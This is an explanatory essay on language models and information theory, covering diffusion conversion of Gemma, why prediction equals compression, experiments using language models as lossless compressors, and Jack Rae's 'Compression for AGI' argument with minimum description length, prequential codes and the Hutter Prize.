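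A laboratory that wants a diffusion model today may well start from a next-token model. Google made DiffusionGemma by converting its existing Gemma 4, and *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) states that the conversion used less than 10 percent as many tokens as the original's training. DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel. In Google's own tests, reported in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, it produced 1,107 tokens per second, against 303 for a Gemma 4 of the same size, but scored lower on every test of quality. Conversion lets laboratories try diffusion with little extra training, but the model still gets most of its knowledge from next-token prediction.

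Hardware has a mixed effect on the choice of objective. Graphics processors are well suited to training a Transformer under either objective. They are poorly suited to generating one token at a time for a single user, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. Guanghan Wang and colleagues put the break-even point of an H100 chip at about 300 operations per byte fetched. A service can approach it by generating one token each for hundreds of users at once, or a block of 32 tokens for each of 8 users. Companies with many customers can do the first, so the main weakness of next-token generation matters less to them. The weakness remains on a personal computer with one user, where DiffusionGemma's speed is most useful.

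Inheritance of this kind can explain why a method remains standard, but not how next-token prediction became standard. In 2019 the leading method was masked training, which had Google's backing, the best benchmark results, and a large community building tools around BERT. Next-token prediction displaced it because it scored every token and produced a model that people could use by writing to it. When training text is plentiful, its measured advantage over whole-sequence diffusion is still more than tenfold after the correction for scoring, and better-tuned settings would have to improve diffusion a great deal to close that gap. The case for inheritance is stronger in two areas. One is the lead that next-token models hold after post-training, since no diffusion model has yet had a comparable investment in post-training. The other is training on heavily repeated text, where the standard recipe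 is probably not even the best form of next-token prediction.

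## Why is predicting text the same as compressing it?

Log-loss and file size are both measured in bits. If a language model's total log-loss on a text is 20 bits, a coding program can use the model to turn the text into a file of about 20 bits, and anyone with a copy of the model can recover the text exactly from that file. The sentence "The cat sat down." from the earlier example takes up 136 bits as plain text, so a 20-bit file would be lossless compression to about a seventh of its size.

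### Code lengths and probabilities

Suppose a weather station sends one report a day. Half of its reports are "dry", a quarter are "rain", an eighth are "fog" and an eighth are "snow". A fixed-length code needs two bits per report. Using 0 for dry, 10 for rain, 110 for fog and 111 for snow reduces the average to ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. The receiver can split a stream of these reports without separators because no codeword is the beginning of another.

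Short codes are in limited supply. Once 0 means dry, no other code can begin with 0, which rules out half of all strings of bits. In general, a code of ℓ bits uses up a share 2^(−ℓ) of the strings, and the shares of all the codes cannot add up to more than one. They therefore behave like probabilities, and the average length is lowest when each share equals the probability of its message. A message with probability P(x) then gets a code of −log₂ P(x) bits, and the average length is what Shannon called the entropy:

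H(P) = sum over all messages x of P(x) × −log₂ P(x)

The weather station has an entropy of 1.75 bits, so no lossless code can have a shorter average length than the one above. The general result is Shannon's source coding theorem, from his 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. No lossless code has an average length below the entropy of its source, and codes for long messages can come arbitrarily close to it.

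A message can also be an entire text. The chain rule then splits its code length into one term per token:

code length = −log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) = sum over i of −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the log-loss on one token, so a model's total log-loss on a text is the ideal code length for that text under the model's probabilities.

### Arithmetic coding by hand

The formula gives the length of the code for a text, but not the code itself. Nobody can list a code for every possible text, and coding tokens one by one wastes space. A separate code takes at least one bit, even for a token with probability 0.99, whose loss is only 0.0145 bits. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, avoids both problems by turning the whole text into one number between 0 and 1.

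The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the tokens in the vocabulary, giving each token a stretch as wide as its probability. It keeps the actual token's stretch, divides that according to the model's next distribution, and repeats the process for each token that follows. Suppose the sender and the receiver both have "The cat slept", and the sender wants to add " on my lap". The probabilities are again invented.

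| Token | Probability | Part of the previous interval | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " on" | 0.5 | first half | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| " my" | 0.25 | third quarter | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 |
| " lap" | 0.8 | first four fifths | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.1 |

The final interval's width is the product of the three tokens' probabilities, 0.1, and −log₂ 0.1 is about 3.3 bits. The encoder then finds the shortest binary string whose range lies entirely inside that interval. A three-digit string covers a range 0.125 wide, which is too wide to fit. The four-digit string 0100 covers the range from 0.25 to 0.3125, which does fit, so the code for the three tokens is 0100.

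A worse model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4. The interval then shrinks to a width of 0.01, which takes about 6.6 bits to specify, or 7 after rounding. The phrase takes 3.3 bits more because this model gives it a tenth of the probability, and log₂ 10 is about 3.3. Rounding adds less than two bits to a text of any length, which is negligible for a page of writing.

To decode, the receiver runs an identical copy of the model on "The cat slept" and divides the interval in the same way. The code 0100 stands for 0.25, which lies in the stretch for " on". The receiver appends " on", runs the model again to decode " my", and then does the same for " lap". At every step, the model's input is the true text so far, as in teacher forcing. A developer can therefore calculate the compressed size from the log-loss without running a coder.

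The two copies must produce the same probabilities, down to the last digit that the coder uses. If the receiver's chip rounds a number differently and this moves a boundary past 0.25, the receiver decodes the wrong token and then gets the rest of the text wrong too. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) is about this problem.

### Entropy plus divergence

So far the code lengths have come from the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Let P be the true distribution of messages and Q the model's. The messages arrive with frequencies P, but their codes have length −log₂ Q(x). Since −log₂ Q(x) equals −log₂ P(x) + log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), the average splits into two parts:

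average code length = H(P) + D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) × log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. For the weather station, a model that gives all four reports a probability of 1/4 needs 2 bits per report, of which 1.75 are entropy and 0.25 are divergence. A model that gives snow a probability of 1/2, fog 1/4, and rain and dry 1/8 each needs 2.625 bits. That is worse than having no model, because a report takes more bits to encode when the model confidently predicts a different one.

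Training can only reduce the divergence, so the average loss cannot fall below the entropy. This limit is lower when the model reads more of the preceding text.

### Measuring the entropy of English

Nobody knows the true distribution of English text, so researchers have to estimate its entropy from how well a person or a model predicts it. Shannon used a person's predictions in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), which defines the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when the language is translated into binary as efficiently as possible. With 26 letters and a space, a code that ignores all patterns needs log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character.

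Shannon asked a subject to guess a passage letter by letter and recorded how many guesses each letter took. When the subject could see the preceding 100 characters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon then imagined an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the passage from the numbers alone, writing down his third guess, for example, when the number was 3. Most of the numbers are ones, so the list compresses well. The twin does the same job as the receiver's copy of the model in arithmetic coding. Shannon calculated from the frequencies of the numbers that the entropy of English lies between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

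The gap is wide because a guess does not show how confident the guesser is. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. If S is the bettor's capital after n letters, starting from 1, the estimate is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ S bits per letter

A bettor whose capital grows tenfold per letter on average has a loss of 4.75 − 3.32 = 1.43 bits. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Matt Mahoney used simulations to compare Shannon's bounds with the known entropies of computer models, and concluded that the true entropy of English is probably 1.1 bits or less. All these figures depend on who does the predicting. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out that Shannon's 1.3 bits came from a single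 subject, and repeat his experiment with a crowd recruited online.

Language models can now replace the human subject in Shannon's experiment and use far more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four open models with one to eight billion parameters on tens of thousands of web pages and measured how the code length per character depends on the length of the preceding text. With 100 characters of context, the results lie within Shannon's bounds. The code length keeps falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, where the measurements end, although Shannon thought that the entropy levels off at about 100. Part of the fall occurs because the models can predict a growing share of tokens almost with certainty.

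This raises doubts about whether English has a single entropy. Poems take more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia, and their curve seems to level off. For the web pages, however, Scheibner and colleagues cannot rule out Wolfgang Hilberg's old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, which would mean that the new information in a text grows more slowly than its length. Their results are upper bounds, because a model's code length includes its divergence from the real text. Some test pages may also have been in the training data, which would make them look more predictable than they are, so the researchers included dated news articles that the models could not have seen.

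The theoretical paper *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reuses these measurements and attributes the slow fall to a reader gradually working out which grammar a text follows. Its formula fits the curve about equally well over a wide range of parameter values, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The constant E in the Chinchilla formula, 1.69 nats per token, is another estimate of a floor. At four bytes per token, this is about 0.6 bits per byte, close to Shannon's lower bound, although the training text, alphabet and context length all differed from his.

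### From compressor to predictor

The argument also works in reverse. Because the code lengths of a lossless compressor behave like probabilities, any such program contains a probability model, whether or not its programmer had one in mind. To extract it, compress the text so far, then compress it again with each possible next symbol attached. If ℓ is the compressed length in bits, then

P(next symbol | text) = 2^(ℓ(text) − ℓ(text + symbol))

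A symbol that adds one bit gets a probability of 1/2, and one that adds nine bits gets 1/512. In practice, these probabilities need rescaling so that they add up to one.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) generated text with gzip, a common compression program that replaces repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. They gave it 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords and generated 100 more, one byte at a time. The output was almost entirely gibberish. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B continued the same article with plausible sentences about hereditary titles, though not all of them were true.

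The comparison is somewhat unfair to gzip, as Delétang and colleagues acknowledge. Gzip saves space when a whole string repeats, but their procedure tests one byte at a time, so it misses continuations that save space only several bytes later. Even a poor text generator can be useful as a predictor. Since at least 2000, for example, researchers have classified documents by topic by checking which of several text collections helps most in compressing each one.

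### Testing language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Meta, mainly tested how well predictive models compress data. They prepared three one-gigabyte datasets: English Wikipedia text from 2006, grayscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet photos, and audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They cut each dataset into chunks of 2,048 bytes, and the models compressed each chunk without access to earlier ones.

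Chinchilla accepts only text, so the researchers turned each byte of image or sound into one of 128 text characters by removing its last bit. They stored that bit separately and counted it in the result. Conventional compressors compress small chunks less well, so the researchers also ran those on whole files. The rates below are compressed size as a percentage of original size, not counting the models' weights.

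| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| gzip, chunks | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip), whole file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG (image format), whole file | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (audio format), chunks | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, chunks | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
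| Chinchilla 1B, chunks | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla 70B, chunks | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

The paper's abstract gives lower, often-quoted figures for Chinchilla 70B: 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech. A later version keeps these figures in its abstract but has 48.0 and 21.0 in its results table. Both pairs differ by exactly 4.6 points, which looks more like an accounting correction than a new experiment. The table's figures are safer to use because they agree with its other columns and later researchers have used them for comparison.

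Compressing text to 8.3 percent of its original size takes 0.66 bits per byte. That rate is impressive, but Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and the test file is full of predictable formatting codes.

The image and speech results are more surprising, because Chinchilla's training data was text. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so it can adapt to a photograph only by using earlier bytes in the same chunk as context. The researchers found that compression improves as a chunk goes on. The small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, lacks this ability and more than doubles the size of the images because it predicts their bytes poorly. No model shrinks the random bytes, whose entropy is already eight bits per byte.

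It is less clear how far this generality extends. PNG was a weak baseline on such small gray patches, where even the general-purpose LZMA2 did slightly better. The researchers had also reduced the speech recordings from 16 bits per sample to 8. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) used the same speech collection at the full 16 bits. Llama 2 7B, a model trained on text, compressed it to 61 percent of its original size, while FLAC reached 57 percent. Llama also compressed less than FLAC on every other dataset except an 8-bit set of spoken digits, which FLAC made larger.

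A much smaller network that Long and colleagues trained on audio compressed the 16-bit speech to 47 percent of its original size, well ahead of FLAC. But on 24-bit music FLAC did better, reaching 61 percent against 68 for this kind of network. One explanation they give is that the last bits of a 24-bit recording are mostly inaudible noise. If so, better prediction would help little there, and FLAC's simple code for small random errors may already be close to the best possible. The claim that a text model is a general-purpose compressor therefore seems to hold only for some kinds of data.

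### Counting the weights

The receiver needs Chinchilla to decode any of these files. At two bytes per parameter, its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, while the data being compressed takes up one gigabyte. Delétang and colleagues also report an adjusted compression rate, which adds the size of the weights to the compressed size before dividing by the original size. For Chinchilla 70B on text, this rate is 14,008.3 percent. It measures a two-part code, which sends the model first and then the data encoded with it.

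On this measure, Chinchilla would beat gzip only on texts larger than about 580 gigabytes, if each kept the same compression rate. The small Transformer does much better because its weights add only 0.7 percentage points. Its total on Wikipedia is 17.7 percent, which beats gzip and LZMA2. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has a best model size, which grows with the data. Beyond that size, extra parameters take up more space than they save.

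*Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers disagree about whether to count a model's parameters as part of the compressed size. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) leaves them out because their size becomes negligible once a model compresses enough data. The right choice depends on the question. If two people already have the same model and want to exchange messages, they don't need to send the parameters. If the claim is that a model has found a short description of some data, that description has to include the model's 140 gigabytes of parameters. A prequential code can avoid sending them, however, because the receiver trains an identical model as the data arrive.

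Delétang and colleagues also treat tokenization as a form of compression. Tokenization is lossless, so in theory it should not affect the final compressed size. In their tests, replacing single characters with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens improved the compression rate of a Transformer with 200,000 parameters from 22.9 to 19.3 percent, but worsened the rate of a Transformer with 38 million parameters from 6.4 to 9.0 percent. Merging common strings in advance apparently helps a network that is too small to learn them, while a larger network can already predict the characters well enough.

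### LMCompress

If prediction determines compression, a model trained on the right kind of data should compress better than a general one. Li, Huang and colleagues built LMCompress on this principle in *Understanding is Compression* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025). LMCompress feeds a model's predictions to an arithmetic coder, as Delétang and colleagues did, but uses different models for different media. It uses OpenAI's next-pixel model iGPT for images and video, a network trained on raw audio bytes for sound, and Llama 3 8B for text, fine-tuned on documents from the same field as the text being compressed.

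The published results include encoding times on one A100 graphics processor. Each row compares LMCompress with the conventional program that compressed the data most.

| Data | Conventional program | LMCompress |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | JPEG-XL: 31.2%, 96 seconds | 14.6%, 12.9 hours |
| Video, static scenes | H.265: 21.1%, 16 seconds | 13.1%, 30.9 hours |
| Speech | OptimFROG: 25.4%, 532 seconds | 18.3%, 274 seconds |
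| Medical abstracts | zpaq: 25.1%, 273 seconds | 9.1%, 51 minutes |
| Legal texts | zpaq: 15.9%, 353 seconds | 4.9%, 100 minutes |

The gains are large for every medium, again not counting the size of the model's weights. Fine-tuning improved the text results less than one would expect from the idea behind the system. It lowered the compression rate from 5.86 to 4.90 percent on legal texts, but only from 9.08 to 9.06 percent on medical abstracts, perhaps because Llama 3's training data already included plenty of medical writing.

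No compressor can beat the limit set by Shannon entropy on average, although Li and colleagues claim to have shattered it in the 2024 version. They actually beat programs with poor models of the data, whose code lengths were far above the entropy. The supplement to the published article gives the usual account, that the code length gets closer to the entropy as the model better approximates the true distribution.

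### What the equivalence leaves out

Code length doesn't measure computation, so comparing compression rates alone can make an impractical method look like an obvious improvement. In the table above, halving the size of the photographs took almost 500 times as long. *Lossless data compression by large models* also tested a small image model with 0.3 billion parameters, which finished in 20 minutes but reached only 28.6 percent, barely better than JPEG-XL. The paper's reported times cover only encoding. Decoding has a further limitation, because the receiver must decode each token before predicting the next.

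A short code length doesn't guarantee good samples either. Imagine a program that, for each text, has a 99% chance of producing random tokens and otherwise uses an excellent language model. It gives every real text at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its code is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits longer. Over a thousand tokens, this raises the average loss by less than 0.007 bits per token, which few people would notice, even though about 99 of every 100 texts it generates are noise. Real language models don't fail in this way, and Delétang and colleagues note that lower loss has usually come with better generated text, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

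Lossless compression also has to preserve the exact wording. If an answer could say "big" or "large", the code must record which, although most readers wouldn't care. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how much shorter a message can be when only its usefulness matters. They reduced chatbot answers to about 3 percent of their original size by asking a model for a concise rewrite and compressing that. They then let Claude Haiku, a small model, ask the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, so that only ten bits passed between them. Haiku then solved 23 percent of the school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong and Opus had got right. It solved 19 percent when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement did not come from the ten bits.

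It is harder to say whether a model that compresses data well also understands it. Mahoney wrote that predicting text as well as a human is equivalent to solving the problem of artificial intelligence. Language models now reach code lengths within the bounds that Shannon derived from his human subject, yet people still disagree about whether the models understand anything. Li and colleagues argue that understanding makes compression possible, and they offer LMCompress as evidence. But they measure understanding only by the compression rate, so their results show only that models predict data better when they have been trained on similar data.

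The equivalence between prediction and compression is not evidence of what a model has learned, because it applies equally to Chinchilla, gzip and a table of word counts. A program that had stored a book could compress that book to almost nothing, but the stored copy would not help it compress new text. A low code length on new text means that the model has learned regularities that hold beyond its training data. These may be regularities in spelling and style, or in the things the text describes. Log-loss measures their combined effect on code length, so finding out which ones a model has learned takes other tests, such as the benchmarks whose scores *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compares with compression rates.

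## What did Jack Rae argue in "Compression for AGI"?

On February 27, 2023, Jack Rae gave an online talk, "Compression for AGI", at Stanford University's MLSys Seminar. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. Rae was then leading a team at OpenAI, after eight years at DeepMind, where he headed the language-model group that produced Gopher and the Chinchilla scaling rule. In his abstract, sent to the seminar's mailing list (Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*), Rae wrote that large models were beginning to confirm a hypothesis more than 70 years old that a statistical model that compresses its source data better also learns more general capabilities from it.

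Jack Rae argued that researchers who want general intelligence should pursue better compression, because the shortest description of a body of data is also the one that generalizes best to new data. He described generative models, which assign probabilities to data and can produce more of it, as lossless compressors, and said that, of these, the largest language models compress text best.

The equivalence between log-loss and code length already shows that generative models can act as lossless compressors. The rest of Rae's argument is harder to accept, because it isn't obvious why a short description should generalize, and a network with 65 billion parameters doesn't look like a short description.

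### Minimum description length

The idea that short descriptions predict well goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a method for predicting any sequence. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k), and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' next outputs. Short programs dominate the average because each extra bit halves a program's weight. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which tries to approximate the method with a neural network, calls it the best possible prediction algorithm in theory. Nobody can run the method itself, because no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever produce the data.

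The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Jian Li's lecture slides from Tsinghua University, *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, illustrate this with three strings: "ab" repeated many times, a random jumble of characters, and the digits of π. The digits of π look as random as the jumble, but a short program can print any number of them.

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into something statisticians could use, the minimum description length principle. It replaces the set of all programs with a chosen family of models and picks the model with parameters θ that minimizes

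description length = L(θ) + L(x | θ)

Here L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(x | θ) is the code length of the data x under that model, −log₂ p_θ(x). Together they form a two-part code. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) explains that the description of the model holds regularities that recur across the data, while the code for the data holds whatever is specific to the sample.

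Suppose a weather station reports only "dry" or "wet", and eight of its first ten reports are "dry". Without a model, the ten reports take ten bits. A two-part code first sends the number of dry days, which is one of eleven possibilities and takes 3.5 bits. It then sends the reports, encoded with a probability of 0.8 for "dry", which takes 7.2 bits. The total is 10.7 bits, which is longer than the code without a model, so the model is rejected under the principle. Ten days are too little evidence of a dry climate. With 800 dry days in 1,000, the model takes 10 bits but shortens the reports from 1,000 bits to 722. The principle thus guards against overfitting without separate test data.

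A counting argument explains why short rules tend to generalize. There are few of them, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one fitted a great many examples and was still wrong. Suppose a rule takes k bits in a code fixed beforehand and makes no mistakes on n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate on new examples ≤ (k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With δ = 0.01, a rule of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples has an error rate of at most 0.7 percent. For a rule of a million bits, the bound is above 100 percent, so it places no limit on the error rate.

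This supports a weaker claim than Rae's. The bound gives a guarantee for short rules but doesn't show that long ones fail, and it applies only when the new examples come from the same source as the old. Description lengths also depend on the language used. Switching programming languages adds at most the length of a translator, which is negligible next to terabytes of text but could change which description is shortest for ten weather reports. In *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) say machine learning follows the principle of preferring simple explanations because minimizing training error alone can lead to overfitting. That is a good reason to prefer short descriptions, but it does not prove that the shortest one is always best.

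Training also may not find a short description when one exists. Encrypted text has a short description, made up of the original text, the encryption program and the key, but a good cipher makes it practically impossible to find. Li makes a similar objection to treating language models as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. Some very simple programs cannot be learned efficiently, and a Transformer cannot represent some simple computations.

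### Training the model at both ends

Large language models appear to compress very poorly under a two-part code, which counts the model's weights as part of the compressed size, as the adjusted rates of Delétang and colleagues showed. The result can still be poor for a much larger body of text. For Gopher's own training text, which is about 1,200 gigabytes at four bytes per token, the Chinchilla formula implies a two-part code of about 668 gigabytes, of which 560 are weights.

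Rae answered that the sender need not transmit the weights. The sender transmits the training program, which includes the network's architecture, the training settings, and the random seed that determines the initial weights. Both sides then build the same untrained network. The network predicts the first token more or less at random, and the sender uses arithmetic coding to transmit the actual token, which the receiver decodes. Both sides then train their networks on this token in exactly the same way and use the updated networks for the next one. After the last token, the receiver has both the whole text and the trained model.

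Statisticians call this a prequential code, from "predictive" and "sequential". Its length is

description length = length of the training program + sum over i of −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network after training on the first i − 1 tokens. Real training processes tokens in batches, and the two sides can do the same by updating their networks only after each complete batch. The terms of the sum are the training losses that developers record anyway, so they can calculate the code length without sending anything. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula and points out that the training program is tiny compared with the data. The description length is therefore almost exactly proportional to the area under the training loss curve.

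For the weather station, the sender and receiver could both set the probability of "dry" to (dry days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2), which starts at one half. Ten reports with eight dry days then take 9.0 bits, whatever their order, and 1,000 reports with 800 dry days take 727. Both totals are smaller than the two-part code's, which uses bits to state a frequency that the receiver could have learned from the reports.

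Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had tested this on neural networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). The sender and the receiver both have a set of images, and the sender has to transmit the labels. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, belong to ten classes, so sending the labels without a model takes about 166,000 bits. Sending a network with a million 32-bit weights would take almost 200 times as many. Blier and Ollivier first tried variational methods, which save space by describing the weights only as precisely as the data require. These methods explicitly minimize a bound on description length, yet they compressed the labels surprisingly poorly. Prequential coding did much better. With it, large networks can compress their training labels substantially, even when the count includes everything the receiver needs.

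*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) places that experiment in a longer tradition of using description length to measure what neural models learn. Elmoznino and colleagues apply the same idea to a single prompt. As a language model reads a series of worked examples, its predictions for later ones improve, even though its weights stay fixed. The sum of its losses is the length of a prequential code for the series, where the model learns from the prompt instead of through training. Next-token prediction minimizes that sum across many texts, which favors models that infer simple rules from their prompts.

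### A worked example

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a model with 65 billion parameters trains once on 1.4 trillion tokens, at four bytes per token, and its loss averages 1.8 nats per token over the whole run.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.4 trillion × 4 bytes | 5.6 TB |
| Text encoded during training | 1.4 trillion × 1.8 ÷ ln 2 ÷ 8 bytes | 0.45 TB |
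| Weights, if the sender had to add them | 65 billion × 2 bytes | 0.13 TB |

The prequential code shrinks the text by a factor of about 12. Including the weights in the compressed size would lower the factor to 9.6, which is still respectable. With this much text per parameter, the size of the model is no longer much of an objection. The choice of code matters most for models like Gopher, which were trained on little text for their size.

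Rae's real example on about this scale was LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta had announced the models and published their training loss curves three days before the talk. The larger models have lower curves, so the area under them is smaller after any given number of tokens. Rae estimated that LLaMA compressed its training text about 14-fold. These curves support his claim about large models better than the compression records of Li and colleagues do, because those records leave out the size of the weights.

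The prequential code also puts a price on learning. The early tokens take more bits than they would under the finished model, because the network has not yet learned to predict them. For Chinchilla, with D = 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues puts this excess at

B × D^(1−β) × β/(1 − β)

nats, or about 16 gigabytes. A receiver who starts with an untrained network therefore needs only 16 gigabytes more than one who already owns the finished model, although the finished model's weights take up 140 gigabytes. The true figure is probably higher, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to the final losses of separate runs, and the loss partway through a single long run tends to be worse. Even so, the size of the weight file is a poor guide to how long a description of the learned regularities has to be.

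### The Hutter Prize

Rae compared LLaMA's 14-fold compression with the best result in the Hutter Prize, then 8.7-fold. Marcus Hutter, a researcher known for a mathematical theory of general intelligence, launched the prize in 2006 with 50,000 euros, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* episode. The prize is now 500,000 euros, and entrants compress one gigabyte of English Wikipedia. Its organizers argue that good compression is closely related to intelligence, and that intelligence is a slippery concept while "file sizes are hard numbers".

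An entry's size includes the program that restores the file, so nobody can hide Wikipedia inside the decompressor. The rules also limit running time and memory. If L is the size of the previous record and S the size of the new one, the winner receives

500,000 × (1 − S/L) euros

An entry that is 1 percent smaller than the record therefore earns 5,000 euros. Episode 123 of the programming podcast CoRecursive gave the record as 110,793,128 bytes, a 9.03-fold compression.

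These rules exclude a pretrained language model. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, 16 times the size of the file to be compressed. Recent winning programs are based on cmix, which combines the predictions of many small models and adjusts them as it goes through the file. Like Rae's sender and receiver, they use a prequential code. In his talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) describes the best solutions as simple machine learning combined with clever engineering. He thinks it very possible that better solutions will contribute to other fields, but lists the computation required and the memory limits among the contest's drawbacks.

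The gap between 14 and 8.7 is a poor measure of how much more deeply LLaMA understands text, because LLaMA's training text was more than 5,000 times as long as the prize file. In a longer text, the extra bits needed while the model is still learning are spread over more tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives an idea of the difference. For a 70-billion-parameter network trained from scratch on one gigabyte in a single pass, it predicts an average loss of about 4.3 nats per token, which is only about 5-fold compression. That amount of text is well below the range for which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula, and a careful entrant would train more than once on the text already received. Still, a large network trained in the usual way would probably lose to the prize winners on the same file. The two texts also differ in content, since Wikipedia's source files contain a lot of markup.

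### Lossless code and lossy weights

Rae insisted that this compression is lossless. He was answering the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web in The New Yorker earlier that month. JPEG is a lossy image format that saves space by discarding detail.

Both were right, but about different things. The prequential code is lossless because the arithmetic code supplies what the network fails to predict, which takes up 0.45 terabytes in the worked example. Developers do not keep this code, and usually never produce it, so someone who chats with the finished model has only its weights. The weights take up 0.13 terabytes, less than a third of the space the text needs even when compressed, so nobody could recover all 5.6 terabytes of text from them.

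Henry Conklin defends the lossy view in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, which accompanies *Learning is Forgetting*, a research paper he co-wrote. He gives the example of a phone photo that takes up 25 megabytes in raw form and 3 as a JPEG, with no difference that most people would notice. A lossy description can therefore keep nearly everything its users care about. Rae's calculation is based on how well the network predicted each token before training on it, so it doesn't establish how much of the text the finished model retains.

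### Repeated data

The area under the loss curve is a code length only if the model sees each piece of text once. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis that discusses Rae's talk, states this condition. On a second pass, the receiver already has the text, so there is nothing left to send. The losses from that pass are usually lower because the network has already trained on the same text, so including them would make the compression look better than it is.

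The sender and the receiver can still train on old text repeatedly, as long as they count the loss on each token only the first time they predict it. Blier and Ollivier did this by sending the labels in chunks and retraining the network on everything received so far before each new chunk.

Rae's example, LLaMA, breaks the condition slightly. Meta's paper on LLaMA reports that the model was trained on Wikipedia and the book collections more than twice, although these made up only about 9 percent of the tokens. Duplicate web pages cause a similar problem even within a single pass. If someone copied every page in a corpus ten times, a good model would compress the corpus nearly ten times better without learning anything more about the world.

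The thesis also tests whether the area under the loss curve is smaller for simpler rules. In its experiment, a small network learned to label four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle) with two binary digits each. It learned each of the 256 possible assignments of labels separately. In eight of these, one digit always gives the color and the other the shape. The network learned these eight faster than the 16 others that also give each object a different label. Across all 256 assignments, the area under the curve correlated with the length of a short written description of the assignment, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.69 in the twelve settings that used a plain network.

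This is decent evidence that networks tend to learn simple rules first, at least in toy problems, but the result depends on the training method. With a small ResNet, an image network, one training algorithm gave a correlation of 0.67. Adam, another algorithm, gave −0.51 with the same loss function, which means the network learned the more complicated assignments faster. Adam and its relatives are the usual choice for training language models.

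### Which text, and which model

A model that compresses a corpus better isn't necessarily better at predicting the parts that matter to people. Suppose one in every 100,000 of the corpus's 1.4 trillion tokens is a crucial step in a difficult argument, and a better model encodes each of those tokens in one bit instead of four. This saves about 5 megabytes. A second model that instead saves 0.01 bits on every token, perhaps by predicting punctuation and formatting better, saves 1.75 gigabytes, over 300 times as much, but most users would prefer the model that can follow the argument.

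Noise makes the problem worse, because passwords, serial numbers and random identifiers add many bits to the total that no model can save, and the model learns nothing from them. Fraser notes that even simple noise is a big problem for compressing images. Kolmogorov's structure function offers a partial remedy, and Li uses it to separate the regular part of a string from its randomness. In a two-part code, the model should hold the regular part. The sum of the training losses combines both parts, so a model can learn very different amounts from two corpora with the same code length.

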